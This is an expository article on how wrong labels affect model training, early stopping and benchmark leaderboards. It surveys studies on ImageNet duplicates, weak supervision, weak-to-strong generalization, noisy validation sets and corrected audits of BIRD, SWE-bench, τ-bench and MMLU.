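ImageNet may even penalise models for memorising training labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes a study which found that duplicate images in the training and validation sets had different labels, apparently because ImageNet's makers had removed duplicates only within each class. A model that repeats the training label for such an image is marked wrong on the validation set, whichever label is right.

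None of these audits counted how many duplicates share the same wrong label. Their figures show how large this kind of error could be, but its actual size is unknown.

### Labels written by rules

Some developers save money by using simple programs to label data, a practice called weak supervision. One rule might label every film review that contains the word "great" as positive. It will then mislabel every negative review that says "not great", in both the training set and the validation set.

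Selecting models by such labels favors a model that imitates the rules. Suppose the rules are right on 80% of examples in a two-class task. A model that imitates them perfectly has a noisy accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of 80%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% disagrees with the rules on at least 10% of examples, because its true accuracy is 10 percentage points higher than theirs, so its noisy accuracy cannot exceed 90%. The more accurate model therefore ranks lower, however large the validation set is.

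Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, measured the effect on eight English datasets for tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text. They trained the language model RoBERTa on rule-written labels using several methods, including plain training and techniques designed to resist label noise. They chose the settings for each method in three ways: by score on a clean validation set, by score on a validation set labelled by the rules, and at random. They compared the results with the accuracy of the rules, since a model that does no better than its rules is not worth training.

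Every method beat the rules when the validation labels were clean, but only barely when the labels were rule-written. Selecting models with the rule-written labels worked no better than choosing their settings at random.

A few clean labels were enough to restore it, and for most datasets the benefit levelled off at around 30 clean examples per class, or 200 sentences for the name-finding tasks. But Zhu and colleagues found that training directly on as few as ten clean examples per class often gave a more accurate model than using them to select among models trained on thousands of rule-written labels.

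They caution that the rules in these datasets were often very simple and that RoBERTa had already learned a great deal of English, so a few clean examples helped a lot. They also note that a developer who knows the noise rate in advance may be able to choose some settings without clean labels. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) tests weak supervision on tasks meant to be more realistic. It still counts weak supervision as useful only if it clearly beats a model trained on the clean validation labels alone.

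### Labels written by a weaker model

Labels can also come from a model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for people supervising future systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The models, from the GPT-4 family, are now outdated, but the experiment remains one of the clearest measurements of how a stronger model copies a weaker model's errors.

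They measured success by the performance gap recovered. If the teacher is 60% accurate and the student would reach 90% with true labels, a student that imitates the teacher perfectly recovers none of the gap, and one that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels recovers half of it.

Students usually did better than their teachers, but they also copied some of their errors. They often agreed with the teacher on more examples than the teacher got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share its mistakes on at least 10%. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Since it had seen each example at most once, it was learning how the teacher makes mistakes rather than memorising individual examples.

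Burns and colleagues then compared ways of choosing when to stop training. On 22 language tasks, stopping at the highest true accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Stopping by agreement with the teacher's labels captured about a third of this benefit. On a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, stopping by true labels gained about 5 points over training to the end. Burns and colleagues call using the true labels this way cheating, because nobody has them in the situation they want to imitate. They also note that picking the best of many noisy test scores slightly overstates the gain.

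Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller students did, even without early stopping. This seems to contradict the finding on ImageNet, possibly because a small model's errors are hard for another model to predict, whereas the confusion between two similar snakes follows from their appearance. Burns and colleagues warn that their result may be too optimistic for human labels, because future models will have learned from human writing and may find human errors easy to imitate. Which model copies more errors therefore depends on both the models' capacity and how easily the errors can be learned from the available data.

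Three papers from 2025 support the main finding. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that three series of language models overfitted significantly to the teacher's wrong labels on mathematical problems. Filtering out the wrong labels only partly helps, because it can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard ones. A method that improves both the labels and the questions recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives limits on the student's error and advises against training it for too long. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves for a simplified network that, when teacher-labelled data are plentiful, a student stopped early can outperform its teacher.

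Benchmark makers now also use models as annotators. Volkov and colleagues warn that if a model labels a benchmark that is later used to evaluate it, the score may measure agreement with its training rather than ability. A model trained on the annotator's answers has the same advantage as the model that imitates the rules for film reviews, and a more accurate model loses a point each time it answers correctly where the annotator was wrong.

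## Choosing when to stop training with noisy validation labels

A neural network learns in repeated passes over its training data, called epochs, and a developer can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each one. A run of 100 epochs can therefore produce 100 candidate models, and the developer has to choose one. In early stopping, the usual method, the developer scores each checkpoint on a validation set, ends training when the score stops improving, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score.

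When to stop training matters a great deal if some training labels are wrong, because the last checkpoint is often much worse than an early one. Validation labels from the same source contain the same kinds of errors, which could make a worse checkpoint score higher than a better one. In most experiments with artificial noise, however, the checkpoint chosen using noisy validation labels was close to the best.

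### Why networks memorise wrong labels late

Training changes the network's parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the average loss. Correctly labelled pictures of cats push the parameters in similar directions, while those with random wrong labels push them in many different directions and largely cancel out, so the network learns the common pattern first. Once it fits the correct labels, most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong ones. A large enough network can reduce that loss by memorising the wrong labels individually.

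Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured how quickly a small network learned wrong labels while training on MNIST's handwritten digits for 200 epochs. With 40% symmetric noise, the network still predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images after five epochs. It reproduced 10% of the wrong labels by epoch 12, half by epoch 20 and 90% by epoch 45.

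The table gives averages over ten runs at each noise rate. The values in the last two columns come from applying the earlier formula for symmetric noise to the measured true accuracies.

| Noise rate | Best epoch | True accuracy, best epoch | True accuracy, epoch 200 | Expected noisy accuracy, best epoch | Expected noisy accuracy, epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6 | 97.3% | 85.5% | 77.9% | 68.7% |
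| 40% | 4.9 | 96.5% | 65.9% | 58.1% | 41.1% |
| 60% | 4.1 | 94.8% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 21.0% |
| 80% | 3.1 | 86.3% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 11.1% |

On holdout data, accuracy measured against noisy labels rises and falls with true accuracy, though by less. The model's agreement with its training labels, however, keeps rising. At 40% noise, it goes from 59% at epoch 5, about the share of labels that are correct, to 98.7% at the end of training, so a developer can't tell from the training score alone when to stop.

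The network can start reproducing wrong labels much sooner when they follow a simple rule. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested pair noise, in which a mislabelled digit gets the label of the next digit. At a noise rate of 40%, the network reproduced 21% of the wrong labels after a single epoch, compared with 0.8% under symmetric noise. It made the same mistake about as often on correctly labelled images of those digits, so it was not memorising individual images. Early stopping offers less protection against errors like these, as Burns and colleagues found with labels from a weaker model.

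### Stopping on noisy accuracy

Toner and Storkey tested early stopping with noisy validation labels on ten noisy image datasets. They added symmetric and asymmetric noise to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also used two datasets in which the noise depended on the image. In one of these, the wrong labels came from a weak classifier's predictions on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

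Toner and Storkey trained networks on each dataset with six loss functions, three times each. The losses were cross-entropy, which is standard for classifiers, and five others used to resist label noise. They stopped training when noisy validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs (a limit called the patience) and kept the best checkpoint as the final model. They compared this with the same rule using correct validation labels, and with training for the full 100 to 150 epochs.

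Using noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training matched or beat using correct labels in 93% of the 60 settings. For example, with cross-entropy on MNIST at 80% symmetric noise, stopping on noisy labels gave a true accuracy of 88.4% and stopping on correct labels gave 88.3%, compared with 34.2% for training to the end.

The 93% figure uses a lenient definition of a match: the two averages, each plus or minus its standard deviation, only have to overlap. For example, on EMNIST with squared error loss, noisy stopping averaged 53.9% and clean stopping 75.1%, which counts as a match because the noisy result had a standard deviation of 28 points. If we compare only the averages, noisy stopping was ahead or no more than a point behind in 49 of the 60 settings, and more than two points behind in five.

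Toner and Storkey also raised the noise rate step by step on two datasets. The two rules gave almost the same results while the noise was class-preserving, and diverged once it was not. This happened at 90% for symmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST and at 33% for asymmetric noise on MNIST, the rate at which a wrong label becomes as likely as the true one for some digits.

### When training to the end did better

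In about a quarter of the settings, training to the end gave a higher average accuracy than stopping early based on noisy validation labels. The clearest case was CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, where 40% of the images in five classes were labeled as a similar class, such as a truck labeled "automobile". There, training to the end did better with all six loss functions. It also did better than stopping based on correct labels, so errors in the validation set cannot be the main reason.

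The patience of ten epochs was probably too short. Toner and Storkey's appendix includes plots of complete training runs on this dataset, which show the checkpoint with the highest noisy validation accuracy in the whole run. The table compares that checkpoint's true accuracy with the results of the main experiment. The last column comes from single runs, and the other columns are averages of three runs.

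| Loss | Stopped on noisy labels | Stopped on correct labels | Trained to the end | Highest noisy accuracy in a complete run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| Squared error | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 82.5% | 82.1% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 81.4% | 81.4% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| Forward-corrected cross-entropy | 84.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
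| Backward-corrected cross-entropy | 74.9% | 76.9% | 84.8% | 85.2% |

The checkpoint selected from the whole run using noisy labels beat the average final result for every loss function. Toner and Storkey warn that true accuracy can fall and then rise again, and that the second peak can be higher when only about 5% of labels are wrong. If possible, a developer should therefore finish the run before choosing a checkpoint, or at least set a long early-stopping patience.

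### Why the two accuracies peak together

Toner and Storkey had not expected the rule to work so well beyond symmetric noise. It failed badly when used to choose the depth of a decision tree. Their upper limits on the loss are also far too loose to explain why networks usually came within a point of the best result, and they describe their theory as incomplete.

Their appendix offers a partial explanation, based on how the frequency of each kind of mistake changes during training. Under class-preserving, class-conditional noise, every mistake lowers expected noisy accuracy, though some may lower it much less than others. If every kind of mistake becomes rarer until a certain epoch and more common after it, expected noisy accuracy must peak at that epoch, as true accuracy does.

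To check the condition, Toner and Storkey trained a network on images of three digits. Each image had a 55% chance of keeping its correct label, and 30% and 15% chances of receiving the two wrong labels. The network predicted the more probable wrong class least often at epoch 5, and the less probable one least often at epoch 6. A test with five classes of CIFAR images gave a similar result.

Decision trees of different depths may not meet this condition, because an extra level can remove one kind of mistake and add another, whereas successive checkpoints of a network usually differ only a little. The explanation is still incomplete because it does not account for why all kinds of mistake a network makes should reach their lowest point at about the same time.

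It also applies only to versions of one network from a single run. Toner and Storkey suggest that their findings support the common practice of comparing training methods by noisy test accuracy, but their experiments do not test this, and two methods can make quite different mistakes.

### Medical images with real errors

Noisy validation labels were less reliable in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, which compares ordinary training with ten methods for handling label noise on seven datasets. For each method, it reports test accuracy at the best checkpoint, at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the noisy validation labels, and averaged over the last five epochs. The table shows some of the results for ordinary training.

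| Images and noise | Best checkpoint | Chosen on noisy labels | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, 20% symmetric | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| Tissue slides, 50% symmetric | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Tissue slides, 50% instance-dependent | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Tissue slides, 90% instance-dependent | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Retinal photographs (DRTiD), real errors | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
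| Retinal photographs (Kaggle DR+), real errors | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), real errors | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

The instance-dependent noise imitates plausible human mistakes. A classifier trained on correct labels estimates which wrong classes each image most resembles, and the wrong label is drawn from those estimates. At 50% noise, selecting with the noisy labels still gave a checkpoint almost as good as the best one. At 90%, none of the methods learned much, and no checkpoint was good.

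On the three datasets with real errors, the chosen checkpoint was on average 3.5 points below the best one across 33 combinations of method and dataset. In 13 of these, it was worse than the average of the last five epochs. Chance may explain part of this, since DRTiD has only 400 validation images. The comparison also slightly overstates the gap, because the best checkpoint was selected on the test set. A few entries in the benchmark's tables even put the chosen checkpoint above the best one, which should be impossible, so small differences are weak evidence.

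The labelling may also be a cause. In DRTiD, community health workers supplied the noisy labels and experts supplied the correct ones. If the health workers often misjudged the same kinds of images, the networks may have learned their errors.

### Label Wave

Using a validation set also leaves fewer examples for training. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) propose Label Wave, a stopping method that doesn't need a validation set. It counts how many of the network's predictions on the training set change from one epoch to the next.

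The count falls at first, as the network learns the common patterns. When it begins to fit the wrong labels, its predictions on other training examples become less stable too, so the count rises. It falls again later, once the network has settled into memorising individual labels. The best time to stop is usually near the first low point. The procedure is as follows:

1. After each epoch, record the network's predicted class for every training example.
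2. Count the predictions that differ from those of the previous epoch.
3. Average the counts over the last few epochs to smooth out random variation.
4. If the average is the lowest so far, save the network and reset the patience counter. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
5. When the counter reaches its limit, stop and restore the saved network.

The count uses no labels, although the network itself learns from the noisy ones.

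Yuan and colleagues tested the rule at noise rates from 20% to 80%. The checkpoint it chose was on average 0.25 to 0.93 points less accurate than the best one under symmetric noise, and 0.15 to 0.88 points less accurate under instance-dependent noise. The gap did not grow steadily with the noise rate.

They also compared Label Wave with ordinary early stopping on noisy holdout sets of different sizes. The next table shows the true accuracy with cross-entropy and 40% symmetric noise.

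| Dataset | 5% held out | 10% held out | 20% held out | 30% held out | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 79.9% | 78.9% | 77.4% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 48.4% | 46.0% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Label Wave has an advantage here because it trains on all the data. To compare the rules more directly, Yuan and colleagues gave both the same subset of 250 to 16,000 examples. One rule counted changed predictions on the subset, and the other used it as a holdout set. Larger holdout sets made the ranking of checkpoints more accurate but left less data for training, so the checkpoints were worse. They report that counting changed predictions selected checkpoints more precisely, even on small subsets, and that its accuracy advantage was largest with high noise and large holdout sets. A developer could recover the lost training data by finding the best epoch with a holdout set,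 then retraining on everything for that many epochs.

Label Wave fails when the count has no clear low point. According to Yuan and colleagues, this can happen when very few labels are wrong, or when strong regularisation prevents the network from fitting the errors. They add that early stopping may be unnecessary in such cases. At 10% symmetric noise, the rule still worked, choosing a checkpoint about half a point below the best one.

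### Susceptibility to new wrong labels

Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, measure how readily a network fits new wrong labels. In one demonstration, they trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with correct labels and one with 50% label noise. They then trained each on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network trained on correct labels took 99 steps to predict "cat", and the one trained on noisy labels took two.

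Their measure, susceptibility, replaces this long test with a single step:

1. Give random labels to a small batch of inputs.
2. After each epoch, copy the network and train the copy for one step on this batch.
3. Subtract the copy's loss on the batch after the step from its loss before the step.
4. Average these differences over all epochs so far.

The original network continues training unaffected. A high average means the network quickly adapts to random labels. Among networks of many designs trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.884 with the share of wrong training labels each network reproduced.

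A network can have low susceptibility without having learned the task, so Forouzesh and colleagues also require high training accuracy. The networks they selected this way had an average true accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 77.9% for those selected with knowledge of which training labels were wrong. Susceptibility is probably less precise than Label Wave for choosing an epoch, because it averages over the whole run and so reacts slowly when memorisation begins.

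### A test of stopping rules without holdout labels

Baygorrea and Gomes compared Label Wave and noisy validation with a new rule based on statistical complexity. The complexity of a prediction is the product of its uncertainty and its distance from a uniform guess. It is zero when the network gives every class the same probability or gives one class all of it, and highest in between. The new rule averages complexity over the training set and picks the epoch where the average is highest.

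At noise rates from 20% to 80%, this rule lost on average 16.3 points less accuracy than the better of two simple alternatives, training to the end and stopping when the training loss levelled off. Both are weak baselines, with losses of 12 to 66 points. The new rule did about as well as established stopping rules at noise rates up to 40%, but much worse at 60% and 80%. It also did worse than them under pair noise.

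The timing of the complexity peak explains the failures. At 40% symmetric noise, complexity peaked around epoch 6 and true accuracy around epoch 5. At 80%, true accuracy peaked around epoch 3, but complexity did not peak until about epoch 32, when the network had already memorised many wrong labels. Under pair noise, complexity peaked within the first two epochs.

The comparison also leaves open how to set such rules without correct labels. Label Wave requires a patience and a number of epochs to average over, and Baygorrea and Gomes tried nine combinations. They ranked these and seven other rules by their results on correct labels, which a developer would not have. They did not test whether the rules could have been ranked equally well using noisy labels. All their results come from one small network design and two simple image datasets.

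### When the best checkpoint depends on later processing

Developers often process a network further after training. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, studied three common techniques:

- Weight averaging combines the checkpoints from one run by averaging their parameters.
- Ensembling averages the outputs of several networks from separate runs.
- Temperature scaling divides a network's outputs by a constant to adjust its confidence. It never changes the predicted class, so it can change a ranking by log loss but not by accuracy.

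Practitioners usually choose the best checkpoint first and process it afterwards. Ranjan and colleagues found that a checkpoint that is worse before processing can give a better final model. They call this post-hoc reversal, and it was most pronounced with noisy data.

In one experiment, Ranjan and colleagues trained eight networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 images with human labels, about 40% of them wrong. The individual networks had their lowest error around epoch 5. When the researchers averaged the weights within each run and combined the eight networks, the error was lowest around epoch 60. From epoch 5 to epoch 50, the ordinary checkpoints got worse while the weight-averaged ones got better. A developer who stopped at epoch 5 would have missed this improvement, even with perfect validation labels.

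The likely reason is that a network keeps learning useful patterns from correctly labelled examples while it memorises the wrong labels. Its predictions on mislabelled training images changed between epochs about twice as often as its predictions on correctly labelled ones. Averaging the weights cancels many of these unstable effects and keeps the more stable patterns. In the epochs where the order reversed, averaging reduced the training error on correctly labelled images and increased it on mislabelled ones, so the averaged network had memorised fewer wrong labels.

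The best model size changed too. Ranjan and colleagues varied the network's width, measured by the number of filters in its first block. Error was lowest at a width of about 10 for single networks and about 50 for weight-averaged ensembles. Choosing the width by comparing single networks would therefore have led to a network that was too small for the ensemble.

They recommend applying the planned processing during validation and ranking the processed models. On a set of satellite images, this reduced test error by more than three points compared with choosing the checkpoint before processing. On a dataset for training language models to follow instructions, the gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was more than 1.5 times as large. The scores of averaged models also varied less from epoch to epoch, so a checkpoint is less likely to be chosen because of a lucky peak.

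This method still needs a validation set, and averaging removes only errors that differ between checkpoints or runs. If all the networks learn to label huskies as wolves, their average will too.

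## What happened to leaderboards when benchmark labels were corrected

The most direct test of whether wrong labels distort a leaderboard is to correct them and score the same systems again. Several research groups have done this for benchmarks of language models and of agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A label in these benchmarks is a reference answer, a reference query, or a set of tests that a solution must pass. The corrections rearranged some leaderboards almost completely and barely changed others.

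### Sixteen agents that write database queries

The largest changes came in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain English question into an SQL database query. In BIRD, a popular benchmark for this task, human annotators wrote a reference query for each question. An agent gets the point if its query returns the same result as the reference.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited BIRD and a second benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, in three steps:

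1. A language-model agent ran test queries on the database and wrote a report on each example.
2. Two researchers independently checked every example that the agent had flagged, and a group of four settled their disagreements.
3. The researchers looked for the same kinds of mistake in other examples from the same databases.

BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's public development set, had errors in 263 of its 498 examples (52.8%). This count includes 161 errors from an earlier audit. In Spider 2.0-Snow, 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries had errors (62.8%). Human reviewers rejected 46 of the agent's 274 objections to BIRD examples.

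Most errors came from annotators misunderstanding the data. In a student club's database, for example, one event can have several budget entries, and some reference queries did not add them up. Other annotators took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten. The errors counted here include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers, and about 30% of the faulty BIRD examples had an ambiguous question.

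To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random examples from the 1,534 in the full development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41, the question in 19, and the accompanying background information in 17. They then ran 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard on both versions. On average, an agent's result changed from wrong to right on 16.4 examples and from right to wrong on 8.0, a net gain of 8.4 points.

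| Agent | Relative change in score | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | +31% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| GenaSQL | +27% | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | +29% | 14 | 5 |
| GSR | +3% | 4 | 13 |
| Contextual-SQL | Fell | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | Fell | 2 | 11 |

The average agent moved five places. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.32. With 16 agents, that estimate is imprecise and compatible with values from about −0.2 to 0.7.

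### How nine questions separated two agents

CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81%. For 12 of its answers newly marked correct, Jin and colleagues had corrected only the reference query. CHESS's original query already matched the corrected reference in 11 of the 12, so those right answers had been marked wrong. In five of the 12, the annotators had left the keyword DISTINCT out of a count. Without it, a query meant to count patients may count the same patient once for every laboratory test on file.

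Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56% to 52%. On two of those five questions, it had made the same mistake as the annotators, leaving out DISTINCT, and was marked correct. Correcting one such question takes a point from SFT CodeS-15B and gives one to the other agent, so the gap between them changes by two points out of 100.

Nine corrected questions account for 18 of the 23 points by which the gap between the two agents grew, because each changed from wrong to right for CHESS and from right to wrong for CodeS. CodeS may have learned some of the annotators' habits from BIRD's training set, but Jin and colleagues did not test this. In six of the nine cases they had also changed the question or the background information, so CodeS may instead have handled the new version worse.

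Some of the movement did not come from the corrections. CHESS's scores imply that it lost three points on questions whose annotations had not changed, probably because language models do not always give the same answer to the same question.

The new ranking also depends on how the labels are corrected. When Jin and colleagues hand-corrected only the queries, leaving faulty questions and background information unchanged, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected set. A hand-corrected query follows the background information even if it is wrong, so an agent that trusts it can be marked right on one corrected version and wrong on the other.

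### SALUS and the top 30 systems

BIRD's maintainers released an updated development set in November 2025, after a review by doctoral students and engineers. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random questions from the earlier version by hand and judged 68 reference annotations wrong (34%). They found that the update left 47 of the 68 unchanged.

SALUS is their automatic auditing system, which combines evidence from queries written by four language models. It flagged 37.2% of the updated set. On the 200 hand-checked questions, it caught 86% of the errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct annotations. Adjusting for both gives

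estimated error rate = (0.372 − 0.09)/(0.86 − 0.09) = 37%

The 95% confidence interval is 30% to 43%. Other audits of BIRD and the original Spider benchmark have reported error rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they define errors differently.

Zhou and colleagues did not score any systems on corrected labels. They calculated how far 564 faulty questions could shift the gap between two systems by chance. Correcting one question changes the gap by at most two questions' worth of score. If these changes are independent and equally likely to favour either system, then

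standard deviation of the change in the gap ≤ 2√564/1,534 = 3.1 points

A system would need a lead of 5.09 points for 95% confidence that it is better. Among the top 30 systems on the development set, the leader was ahead of each of the next 20 by less than that.

For random errors, this threshold is probably too high, because two systems' scores will not move in opposite directions on every faulty question. But it may be too low if the errors consistently favour one system, as the missing DISTINCT favoured CodeS over CHESS, because the shift then does not average out. The earlier limit of twice the noise rate always holds, but here it is 74 points, which is too large to rule out much.

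### Why a second test set may not help

The official BIRD ranking uses a hidden test set, and it largely agrees with the development ranking. For the top 30 systems on the hidden set, Zhou and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.664, so about 83% of pairs of systems are in the same order on both sets. Their noise model predicts a tau of only 0.41, or about 70% of pairs.

They see the extra agreement as a sign that the two sets share the same kinds of annotation error. They also acknowledge that their model may overestimate the noise, which is quite likely because 3.1 points is a worst-case figure. With less noise, the expected agreement would be higher even without shared errors. The evidence for shared errors is therefore suggestive at best, and outsiders cannot check the hidden labels.

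Even perfect agreement between the two sets would not show that the ranking is right. Suppose that annotators forgot DISTINCT in the answers to 6% of the questions in both sets. A careful agent always includes it where needed, a careless one never does, and both get 80% of the other questions right. On both sets, the careful agent scores 75.2% against the recorded labels and the careless one 81.2%, but their true accuracies are 81.2% and 75.2% respectively.

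Jin and colleagues found that the ranking on their 100 uncorrected questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full, uncorrected development set. Correcting those 100 questions changed the ranking drastically, so the agreement between the two uncorrected rankings was misleading evidence that the order was fairly secure. A second set from the same annotators guards against an unlucky choice of questions but can contain the same mistakes.

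### Software tasks with lenient tests

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software tasks described earlier, uses tests instead of labels. An agent submits a patch, a change to a program's code, and gets credit if the patched program passes. Tests that check too little accept wrong patches, so these errors mostly raise scores.

*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and fixed mistakes in how the benchmark reads test results. On SWE-bench Verified, it identified 169 wrong patches that had passed, and 11 of 45 leaderboard entries changed rank. On SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, it found 176, and 18 of 44 entries changed rank. Amazon's agent had led the Verified leaderboard with 275 solved tasks, four more than the agent devlo. Seven of Amazon's patches and three of devlo's were wrong, which leaves both with 268.

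*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used much stricter tests. Its system wrote tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran, then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The table shows the four highest-ranked agents.

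| Agent | Original score | With UTBoost's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests | Change in rank with SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 1 to 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 2 to 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 61.2% | 3 to 8 |
| EPAM's agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 63.8% | 4 to 3 |

The Spearman correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with SWE-ABS's. The stricter scores may also contain errors, because a new test can reject a correct patch that solves the problem in an unusual way. Yu and colleagues included steps to loosen such tests.

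A fault in scoring software can have an even larger effect. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) studied 4,320 runs on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers and change records in a database. The benchmark's scoring function loads the reference solution into the database and leaves it there. Chen's own software scored each run again after the session, so it often compared the reference solution with itself. Repeating the agents' recorded actions on a clean database lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent came first. The fault did not affect the benchmark's normal scoring, which reads the agent's result before loading the reference solution.

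### Weak evidence from MMLU

Some widely cited rank changes are weak evidence about label errors. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In the Virology sample, 57% did.

They then compared ten models' published results with their scores on the sound questions in five subjects. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to first, but the 16th place came from a longer public leaderboard. Among these ten models it had been eighth, and it tied with three others for first. Only 43 of the Virology questions were sound, so the scores of 86% to 93% correspond to between 37 and 40 right answers, a gap of three questions between the best and worst models.

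On the Human Sexuality questions, GPT-4's score fell from 91% to 43%. Removing faulty questions could explain this drop only if about 84% of the questions were faulty and GPT-4 had matched the recorded answer to all of them. Something else must have differed between the two tests, such as the answer format.

### Why some rankings hardly changed

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that large label corrections had little effect on the ranking of 103 models. The benchmark consisted of images that earlier models had often misclassified. Accepting corrected labels alongside the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the part of the benchmark taken from ImageNet, the rankings before and after correction had a correlation of 0.93, and no top-ten model moved more than two places. Northcutt and colleagues also found that correcting the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test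 sets did not change the order of the models.

A correction reverses the ranking of two systems when the lower-scoring one gains on the other by more than the original gap. Among the leading SWE-bench agents, TRAE was originally 1.4 points ahead of live-SWE-agent. UTBoost's tests lowered TRAE's score by 1.0 point and live-SWE-agent's by 0.6, so TRAE kept a lead of one point. SWE-ABS's tests lowered TRAE's score by 16.6 points and live-SWE-agent's by 12.0, a difference of 4.6, which put live-SWE-agent ahead.

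The error rate limits how far scores can shift. UTBoost strengthened the tests for only 2% of the tasks, whereas Jin and colleagues corrected 48% of their questions. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) found no valid examples in a sample of 250 from a machine-translated Icelandic benchmark, but it did not re-rank any models.

Whether a correction changes a ranking depends as much on the gaps between systems' scores as on the label error rate. A list of 103 models probably includes many that differ widely in accuracy, and a moderate correction leaves these in the same order. A small correction can reverse the order of models with close scores. UTBoost's corrections changed the rank of about a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified entries, but the correlation between the old and new rankings stayed near 1, which suggests that most entries moved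 only a few places.

Wrong labels change a ranking only if they affect the systems unequally. If no system reproduces a wrong label, every system that answers correctly loses a point, and the order of those systems stays the same. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found a clear case of unequal effects among reward models, which rate the answers of other language models. One reward model agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. The benchmark may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. If 5% of the labels are wrong, an advantage of 40 percentage points on those labels adds two percentage points to the score.

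### Scores near the ceiling

Label errors matter more as models improve, because the models make fewer real mistakes while the number of wrong labels stays the same. The table assumes that 5% of the labels are wrong and that no model ever reproduces a wrong label.

| True error rate | Recorded error rate | Share of recorded errors that fall on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
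| 1% | 6.0% | 84% |

A perfect model would score 95% on this benchmark, because 5% of the labels are wrong. A model that is right on 98% of the correctly labelled examples and repeats 78% of the wrong labels would score 97% and rank above it, although its true accuracy is at most 94.2%.

The real differences between models are small when accuracy is near 100%. Two models with error rates below 1% on the correctly labelled examples differ by less than one point on those examples. If 5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, those labels can shift the gap between the two models' scores by up to five points, depending on how many of them each model reproduces.

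Zhou and colleagues report that leading systems score above 80% on BIRD. If 37% of the reference annotations are faulty, a system that never matched a faulty one could score at most 63%, so a score of 80% requires matching nearly half of the faulty ones. Some of these matches may be legitimate, since a faulty query can still return the right result on a particular database, and a system may interpret an ambiguous question as the annotator did.

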